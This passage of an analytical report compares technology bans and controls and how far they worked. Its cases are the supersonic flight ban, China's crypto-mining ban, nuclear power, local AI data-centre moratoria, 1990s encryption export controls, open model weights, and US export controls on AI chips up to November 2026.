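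The ban shrank the market for Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that entered service in 1976. Many other countries had similar rules, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* reports that nearly half of Concorde's planned routes were closed to it. The manufacturers needed to sell about 150 aircraft to break even but sold only 14, seven each to the state airlines of Britain and France.

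The ban was probably not the main reason for Concorde's failure, though. Pan Am, the American airline that others were expected to follow, cancelled its options on 31 January 1973, according to Heritage Concorde, an online archive. The FAA did not issue its final rule until March. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*, written that winter, attributes the decision to Concorde's price and fuel use. A Concorde cost $46 million with spares and had at most 128 seats, while a Boeing 747 cost $25 million and had 375. Concorde also burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger. The article does not mention the ban, although Pan Am must have known it was coming, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970.

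Concorde did badly even on the Atlantic route, which the ban left open. Tickets cost about twice the normal first-class fare, and the aircraft often flew less than half full. British Airways and Air France together lost £47 million on it in the first five years, although their governments had paid for its development. The Soviet Union had no such ban. Its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, began carrying passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977, but the service ended after seven months. The Tu-144 was unreliable as well as expensive, which limits the comparison with Concorde.

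The ban may have done more to prevent a successor. A speed limit gave manufacturers little reason to design a quieter aircraft, because even a silent one could not legally have exceeded the limit over land. Roll Call's *SSTs Could Fly Again as Congress Targets Supersonic Ban* (2018) reports that supporters of repeal made a similar argument to Congress, though they also said research had continued despite the ban. Environmental groups replied that repeal would revive a dirty technology that had already failed.

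In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) notes that the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The ban was still in force in late August, when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the new rule as pending.

The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure of the boom at ground level. Concorde's boom was nearly 2. An aircraft can meet the new limit by flying high and only a little faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock waves upwards. At the right speed and altitude, they turn back before they reach the surface. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, demonstrated this in February 2025.

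The new limit would still exclude aircraft like Concorde. It would also exclude aircraft that soften the boom to a thump instead of keeping it off the ground, an approach NASA is studying with its experimental X-59. The FAA has yet to set noise standards for take-off and landing, and does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification because of this rule alone. The ban has stopped civil supersonic flight over the United States for more than 50 years, and passengers will probably have to wait several more years for such flights.

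### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record and receives new coins. A miner's chance of winning depends on how many guesses its machines make per second, so miners look for the cheapest electricity. In China, many moved their machines every year from coal-powered Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap.

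China's share of the world's bitcoin mining power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The government banned mining outright after this decline, in the early summer of 2021, citing financial stability and energy conservation.

Global Bitcoin mining power fell by 38% in June 2021, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). It reached an estimated daily low of 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on 27 June. By 21 December, about six months later, it had recovered to 194, almost the level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and it set a new record in February 2022.

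This is partly because Bitcoin pays out coins at a nearly fixed rate however many machines are running. The software keeps the rate steady by adjusting the difficulty of the puzzle about every two weeks. If 38% of the machines disappear, the other 62% share all the coins, and each earns about 60% more than before (1 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.6). China's ban therefore made mining more profitable everywhere else, just as thousands of unused Chinese machines came up for sale.

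| Share of world mining power | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | Under 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

The 2021 and 2022 figures come from the Cambridge centre, where Rauchs worked, and the 2026 figures come from an industry estimate, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Kazakhstan was an early favourite among miners because it had cheap power and bordered China. The new demand contributed to electricity shortages, and the government raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. Many miners then left Kazakhstan too.

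The zero for China in August 2021 is misleading. China's reported share jumped to 22% in September, too quickly for anyone to have built that much hidden capacity. The Cambridge researchers think that many miners had carried on in secret, using foreign internet connections to disguise their location, and then grew confident enough to stop hiding it. Such connections also made Germany and Ireland look like mining centres, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either. Since the world total did fall in June, most Chinese miners must have switched off at first. Some of the recovery in July and August, which Rauchs attributed to machines redeployed abroad, may have come from miners in China switching back on.

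Covert mining has persisted in China. The country had 14% of global hashrate in October 2025, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some energy-rich provinces. The share has since slipped to 12%, partly because of enforcement in Xinjiang. But the global total has grown so much that China's miners now have about 115 exahashes per second, whereas the whole legal industry there probably had no more than about 90 in April 2021. They do not necessarily use more electricity than before, because newer machines do far more work per unit of electricity.

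China's ban freed up electricity and drove most of the industry abroad, though evasion was common, so by China's own standards it was a partial success. It did not reduce mining's damage to the climate. Research cited by the Cambridge centre suggests that the ban made Bitcoin's footprint worse, presumably because miners who had used Chinese hydropower for part of the year moved to places that burned more coal and gas.

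Supersonic flight could not escape in the same way, because its product is tied to a place. A passenger flying from New York to Los Angeles gains nothing from a fast flight over another country, but a bitcoin is worth the same wherever it is mined. Mining machines fit in a shipping container and each can pay for itself separately, while an airliner costs billions to develop before the first sale, so losing one big market can make the whole project unprofitable. A supersonic airline also can't operate secretly, because everyone under the flight path hears it. The United States did not act entirely alone, either. If other large countries had welcomed supersonic flight over their cities, manufacturers would have had somewhere to sell.

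### Nuclear power

Electricity falls between these two cases. A country can import it, but only from neighbours and only as much as the power lines can carry. Many countries stopped building nuclear power stations in the late twentieth century, some because the law banned it and others because construction became too slow and expensive.

Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, and then held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to use it. Opponents won by less than one percentage point, and the station never started up. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the last Italian reactors closed in 1990. Germany passed a law to phase out its reactors in 2002 and shut the last three in April 2023. Such bans are simple to enforce but also to repeal. Belgium's parliament cancelled its phase-out in 2025, and Italy's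 cabinet approved a bill that year to allow reactors again, but by then both countries had lost many of the people who knew how to build reactors.

The United States never banned nuclear power nationally. In 1973 its Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. AI Impacts notes that the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and placed no new orders for about 30 years after that. Regulators seldom refused a licence. They added requirements, sometimes to plants already half built, and the owners paid interest on their loans while engineers redid the work.

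Local governments could also withhold cooperation that a plant needed. Federal rules required an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, but Suffolk County decided in 1983 that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in one. The plant was nearly complete by the mid-1980s, and its cost eventually reached about $6 billion. It had never sold power commercially when its owner agreed to close it in 1989.

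Analysts disagree about how much regulation contributed to the decline of nuclear power in America. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs to safety oversight. France's experience partly supports this argument, since it built more than 50 reactors based on an American design in about 20 years, at much lower cost. But France also had a single state utility that repeatedly ordered the same few designs, while American utilities ordered many different ones from several manufacturers.

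Slower growth in demand is another part of the explanation. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities then had more plants on order than they needed, and interest rates were rising. They were already cancelling many reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and they cancelled coal plants too. Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and their colleagues at MIT later found that more than half of the increase in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from equipment.

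Regulators may still be partly to blame despite that finding, because a rule that changes halfway through construction creates this kind of extra supervision. But reactors have remained expensive to build even where the rules were settled. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, used a design that the regulator had already certified and had their licences by 2012. They came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the original estimate of $14 billion. France's latest reactor, at Flamanville, was 12 years late. Regulation probably explains a large part of the rise in costs, but a tenfold increase seems too much for regulation alone to explain.

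Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues from the American case that an industry crushed in one country usually does not move to another, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people that are hard to rebuild. As evidence, he points out that nearly all reactors under construction today belong to types invented before 1970. This is true, but it understates the progress within each type. Construction also continued elsewhere. China connected its first reactor in 1991 and now has nearly 60, but it built them to meet its own demand and would probably have done so whatever the Americans did.

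The bans in Austria, Italy and Germany halted nuclear power in those countries but displaced some of it to France, which sells power to Italy and Germany. In the United States, new construction halted for more than 30 years, while most existing reactors kept running. Nuclear power as a whole was delayed, because building so few reactors kept costs high.

### AI data centres

Opposition to data centres in the United States grew quickly in 2026. Residents object mainly to their noise, their use of electricity and water, and the cost of the power lines they need. Local governments passed more than 300 bans and moratoria between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). In October, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) gave a higher count.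 The two counts may use different definitions, but the number is plainly rising. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures by 4 November and favoured tighter controls in 46 of them.

Most of these measures are pauses rather than permanent bans. The city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted in November to keep refusing applications for rezoning and building permits until 30 June 2027, while officials consider new rules. According to *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026), Woodford County passed Kentucky's first permanent ban in September, and eight other places approved new moratoria in the same week.

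State governments have been more cautious about blocking data centres, since they also want the investment and tax revenue. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). But governors and legislators elsewhere hesitated to follow (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). Maine's legislature had passed a statewide pause in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, partly because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill.

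The bans have had little effect on construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. One reason is that many communities now pass bans before any developer has proposed a project.

The comparison probably understates the eventual effect. Most of the bans are less than a year old, and a developer who plans to open a data centre in 2027 needed land and permits well before then. If the bans matter, the shortfall should appear from about 2028. Counting bans also misses the projects that councils reject one at a time. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing Project Blue, a large data centre, within the city, which would have given it access to the city's water. The developer switched to a cooling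 system that needs much less water and kept the site, just outside the city limits.

Electricity has been a more serious obstacle than land. In 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped agreeing to connect new data centres around Columbus because it lacked the transmission lines. The pause ended in 2025, when state regulators approved a rule that large customers must pay for most of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. More than half of the apparent demand had come from developers unwilling to commit money, which is a reason to distrust large figures for "blocked" projects. In Ireland, the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin from about 2021. In December 2025 the regulator replaced that policy with a requirement that new data centres provide their own generation or storage.

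Developers have found ways around a shortage of grid power. Elon Musk's company xAI brought gas turbines to its data centre in Memphis, then installed more just across the state line in Mississippi. Other developers take over sites that already have a grid connection. Philpot reports that publicly listed Bitcoin mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing. In effect, they are selling AI companies the power supplies and permits they obtained for mining.

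Much of the new construction is going to places with fewer restrictions. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) finds that bans are concentrated around cities, while two-thirds of new facilities are heading for rural areas. Bans may have displaced some of this construction, but developers also had good reasons to choose rural areas anyway, including cheap land. Singapore provides clearer evidence of displacement. It stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they were using so much of its electricity. Developers turned to Johor, across a narrow strait in Malaysia, which had almost no large data centres in 2021 and became one of the fastest-growing markets in Asia within three years.

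Data centres have so far followed the pattern of mining rather than supersonic flight. Their product travels by cable, so a company can train a model in Texas and sell it to customers in New York, and a county that refuses permission makes the remaining sites more valuable. The main difference is that miners could truck their machines elsewhere and restart within months, whereas a large data centre takes years to plan, connect and build. A refusal late in that process can cause a substantial delay, especially if few other sites have enough power. A moratorium across the whole United States would be much harder to escape than hundreds of local ones, because developers would need another country with gigawatts of spare power and, for many destinations, an American licence to export the chips.

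## Export controls on encryption software

In the 1990s the US government tried to control the export of strong encryption software. Software is much harder to block than a data centre, which a county can block because the building has to stand somewhere. Anyone with one copy of a program can make another for almost nothing and send it abroad over a telephone line.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret number, called a key, can read it. After the Second World War its main users were armies and governments, so the United States classed it as a munition, like a rifle or a tank. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications.

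In the 1970s, engineers at IBM and several academics brought cryptography into the open. The NSA hoped for legal power over research and publication, but a committee set up to study the problem recommended only that researchers submit papers voluntarily (Diffie and Landau, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, 2005). The government could still control products, and it used export law to do so.

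The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let officials watch and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more messages in the long run, so by their own standard a delay would be a success.

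### Licences and short keys

A munitions licence covered one product and one named customer, and could take months to get. Software companies sold through resellers and often didn't know who the final customer was. In 1992 the government agreed to treat mass-market programs more like ordinary dual-use goods if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Keys for RSA, a method two computers can use to agree on a key, could be up to 512 bits. Banks and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get stronger encryption.

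Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values (2⁴⁰), and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In January 1996 a student at MIT used an $83,000 graphics computer to test more than 830,000 keys a second. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, and it found the right one in eight. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,750 years. Two years later, however, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a special machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

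RSA keys have to be longer because an attacker breaks them by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every key. According to Information Security News, the first team to factor a 512-bit RSA key, in 1999, needed a supercomputer and hundreds of other machines.

| Key | Permitted use | What it took to break |
|---|---|---|
| 40-bit | Mass-market exports from 1992 | 8 days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers (1995), 8 days on one computer (1996) |
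| 56-bit | Exports generally from 1998 | 56 hours on a machine costing less than $250,000 (1998) |
| 128-bit | American versions of web browsers | Trying every key is still out of reach |
| 512-bit RSA | Agreeing on keys in exported software | 7 months (1999), 4 hours and $75 (2015) |

The NSA had a reason to dislike even 40-bit encryption. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If only a few messages are encrypted, it can record all of those, but widespread encryption, however weak, would hide the interesting messages among the dull ones, and recording them all would fill the disks.

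The limits also weakened software inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. American software companies made about half their sales abroad and disliked supporting two versions of a product. Netscape sold Americans a boxed web browser with 128-bit encryption, but most Americans chose the free download, which had to use weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption as the default worldwide, and American customers who wanted stronger encryption had to replace that part themselves.

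### From PGP to the relaxation of 2000

In 1991 a bill in the US Senate called for makers of communications equipment to give the government a way to read encrypted messages. The programmer Philip Zimmermann responded by writing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In a sworn declaration published by EFF, he said he gave it away so that it would spread before such encryption became illegal. Someone posted it to Usenet, an internet discussion network, in June 1991, and it was soon circulating abroad.

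Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. They then dropped the case in a letter that gave no reason, which his lawyer published (Dubois 1996). A writer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* pointed out that Zimmermann had never exported the program himself, and that the government had still not said whether putting software on the internet counted as exporting it.

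During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book. Zimmermann explained in the preface that readers could scan the pages back into a computer, and that the government would find it politically difficult to ban a book available in any public library. Officials did not try to ban it, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it into a working program.

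The distinction between print and disk also came up in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that source code is a form of expression and that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it gave officials unlimited discretion over what scientists could publish. Four months later the court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

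In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects source code, but said that national security can outweigh that protection. It sent the case back to a lower court because the export rules had just changed. The government had relaxed the controls before any appeals court settled whether they were constitutional, though people often say that the courts struck them down.

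The American industry increasingly worried about foreign competition. By March 1996, one company's survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. The National Research Council read brochures for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses, such as a British program that accepted a one-letter key, but it thought American products were no better on average. A government study the same year found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. The controls did push some work abroad. In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green recalls that the American company RSA hired foreign developers to write its encryption software because importing it was easier than exporting it.

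In 1993 the government offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key and let the government keep a copy of each key. Hardly anyone bought it. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* reports that by 1997 the evidence against any such scheme was overwhelming.

The government then relaxed the controls in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In late 1996 President Clinton moved oversight of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which eased the rules for banks and for products that gave the authorities a way to recover keys. In 1998 the government relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally. In September 1999 it announced that it would let companies export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and it published the new rules in January 2000. *Encryption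 Technology*, also from the Congressional Research Service, reports that by then industry and privacy groups were lobbying hard and five House committees had worked on a bill to loosen the controls.

### Did the controls achieve anything?

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that the encryption controls failed, and that people usually conclude from them that export controls struggle against software anyone can copy. That is true of PGP, but most people never chose an encryption program. They used whatever a few American companies included in their browsers and operating systems. These companies were the chokepoint because, unlike anonymous Usenet users, they could not ignore the law.

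The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies had not filled the gap. The council also pointed out that few Americans used encryption either, so a lack of interest may explain much of the delay. But the controls had also weakened the software Americans used, so the United States isn't a fair comparison. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one.

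Americans could buy a browser with 128-bit encryption by early 1996, while most foreign customers had to wait until 2000. The controls therefore seem to have delayed strong encryption for ordinary foreign users by about four years. They did much less against the NSA's most important targets, because major powers designed their own encryption and hostile governments were the least likely to worry about pirating American software.

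In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, invented the main ideas of public-key cryptography, the basis of secure internet commerce. The agency kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics had worked out the same ideas by 1977, so the secrecy delayed the technology by only a few years.

### FREAK and Logjam

The weak keys remained in use long after the rules requiring them had ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a type of encryption. In the 1990s American websites had to offer foreign visitors weaker, export-grade encryption alongside the strong kind, and many still offered it in 2015.

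That March, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker sitting between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The browser should have rejected the 512-bit key the website sent back, but Apple's software and OpenSSL, which Android used, had a bug that made them accept it. Green reports in *Attack of the week* that the researchers could factor such a key in about 7.5 hours for $104 of rented computing. Many servers used the same key until they restarted, so an attacker who had factored it could read every vulnerable connection he intercepted.

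Scans found that 36.7% of 14 million websites with trusted certificates, including the NSA's own, supported the old keys. SecurityWeek reported that website operators cut the share of all secure web servers offering these keys from 26% to 9.7% within weeks.

Logjam, disclosed later that spring, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a correctly written browser was vulnerable. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2019) found that 8.4% of the most popular secure websites still accepted another type of 512-bit export key. Most of these sites used one of two standard prime numbers. After a week of preparatory computation for each prime, the researchers could break a single connection in about a minute. These flaws would have done little harm if export law had not required developers to build weak keys into their software, though the law did not require the flaws themselves.

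### Are model weights like encryption software?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that when a developer publishes the weights, others can reuse and modify the model. Woodward and Rogoyski think these open-weight models raise the problem of the 1990s in a new form. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites British government research in which a few dozen training examples were enough to remove safeguards within minutes.

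Producing the weights is much harder than writing PGP, which one programmer could do in his spare time. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training a leading model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so a government has only a few developers to watch before a release. If a developer keeps the weights private, a thief has to get past its security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

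Large models are also much easier to copy than to run. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, a common compressed format. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in about three hours, but a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold only about 2% of them in memory. Running the model at a useful speed takes at least one server full of specialised chips, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary home computer.

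These differences matter less for older and smaller models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and hardware is improving too. By their estimate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model for less than ten million dollars, even if the original cost several times as much. Gomes notes that compressed versions of small models already run on consumer machines. A control on weights may therefore preserve a lead in the most advanced models without keeping any particular capability scarce for long.

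The strongest closed models still have some lead. In a British and American government test, they completed a simulated attack on a corporate network six or seven times in ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it once in ten.

Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights, so a government can cut off access by ordering the developer to stop answering. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone, and foreign access to Fable did not return until 1 July. A similar order could not have recalled PGP, because users had their own copies. Like the 40-bit limit, the order also hurt American users.

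An earlier American rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover open weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect.

The politics have also changed, because a government that wants to control weights now has allies in the industry. In the 1990s, American technology companies mostly wanted looser encryption controls. When reports in July 2026 suggested that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

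Controlling powerful AI models would probably require stricter limits than those on encryption. The encryption limits were useful to the NSA because most people accepted the default, even though a determined minority did not. The people most likely to misuse a powerful model for cyberattacks belong to that minority and would look for a copy. Gomes argues that controls should therefore move from the circulation of software to the hardware that trains and runs it, for instance by using chips that allow others to verify what they are doing. Such controls might work for a model the size of Kimi K3, but they would do little about the small models that people already run at home.

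## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines since 2022

Gomes would like governments to control the hardware behind AI, and the United States has done so since October 2022 through export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. The controls are meant to slow one rival, China, rather than halt AI. American companies can buy as many chips as they can pay for, and the chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, may not sell in China go to customers elsewhere. Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. By that standard, delaying China counts as a success, as delay did for CoCom.

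### How an AI chip is made

Engineers first use specialised software, mostly from American companies, to lay out a chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. A factory then builds the design layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer.

A lithography machine uses light to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The two main kinds, according to Lee (2026) in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, are immersion DUV machines, which focus 193-nanometre light through a thin layer of water, and EUV machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum with mirrors. It makes the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the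 same layer several times (multipatterning), but every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment.

Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, deposit new material and inspect the result. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it running. In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts the processor and memory on a common base with thousands of tiny connections.

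| Step | Who holds it | Approximate share | Leading Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (US) | Most of the world market | Huawei |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML | 98.7% | Aishengna |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly 100% together | CXMT |
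| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC | Most | Several smaller firms |

The United States controls only some of these chokepoints, mainly design and several kinds of etching, deposition and inspection machines. It depends on four allies and partners for the rest. It can persuade them to cooperate, or claim authority over foreign goods made with American technology. European governments defied the same claim over the Soviet gas pipeline, but chip companies have mostly complied, probably because they need American parts and software. For example, ASML's EUV light source comes from a subsidiary in San Diego.

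### Thresholds, and chips built to fit under them

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed an export licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 (624 × 8).

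Nvidia kept the same processor, reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the chip in China as the A800. It then did the same with its next chip, the H100, to make the H800. *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* (SemiAnalysis, 2023) reports that Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of these chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that impressed its American competitors.

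In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link speed from the test. It also added a limit on the processing score per square millimetre of silicon, to prevent companies from avoiding the controls by splitting one big chip into several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 against the relevant limit of 2,400. It had about 15% of the H100's computing power but larger, faster memory, so it was poor for training models but quite good for running them.

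The controls on machines developed separately. The Netherlands had withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, under American pressure. Japan restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, and the Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion DUV machines that September. But some of the DUV controls applied only to named companies, not to all of China. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes Chinese chipmakers aggressively buying machines that were banned only for particular firms. It also describes substitute companies that could receive American equipment until officials added them to the list.

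Chinese factories also bought equipment early, spending a record $49.5 billion in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, and China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales that year, compared with 20% more recently. The machines will last for years if serviced, so the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban servicing machines that the leading Chinese chipmakers already own.

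In December 2024 the United States added HBM to its controls. Huawei had by then bought a large stock from Samsung.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. It reversed this decision in July, and in August it agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s if the government received 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials had already summoned Nvidia at the end of July over supposed security flaws in the chip, and they went on to discourage companies from buying it.

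In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, in return for 25% of the proceeds. A rule in January 2026 let officials approve these sales case by case and capped the total at half of what Nvidia sold in the United States. Beijing held up these purchases too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market fell to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The investment firm Bernstein estimates the share at 39% in 2024 and projects 8% for 2026, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. Either way, China's own decisions caused part of the fall. By the autumn of 2025, Beijing was a bigger obstacle than Washington, at least to sales of the H20.

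### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A company that can't import a chip can rent time on one in another country. US law long allowed this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese AI companies therefore rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia.

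Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, became the best-known case. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, which belong to Nvidia's restricted Blackwell generation, and had used others in Thailand. He called this a breach of export rules (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Buying the servers would have been a breach, but renting the ones in Thailand looks lawful under the advice then in force. In early November the company was reportedly also seeking access to Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

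A new rule narrowed this route on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by computing remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule counts computing power as significant above a combined processing score of 12 million, and it adds together the scores of data centres that are linked and work as one.

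That limit is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that companies use to train leading models. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Nvidia's newer B300 scores about 54,000, so about 220 reach it.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials suspected that chips were leaking to China from these countries. American-owned users there are exempt. Within days, the rule led Moonshot to abandon a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

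In early December 2026, Chinese companies could not legally buy Blackwell chips or EUV machines, and the main chipmakers could not buy the better DUV machines either. H200 sales needed individual approval, and large-scale renting abroad needed a licence. Almost all of these restrictions depend on sellers finding out who their customers are and reporting it truthfully. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls provide no way to check how a chip is used after its sale or to detect its diversion through a third country. Toshiba Machine's inspectors had the same difficulty with a machine two storeys high, and an AI chip is easier to hide because it fits in a suitcase.

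### China's countermeasures

China has chokepoints of its own. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States.

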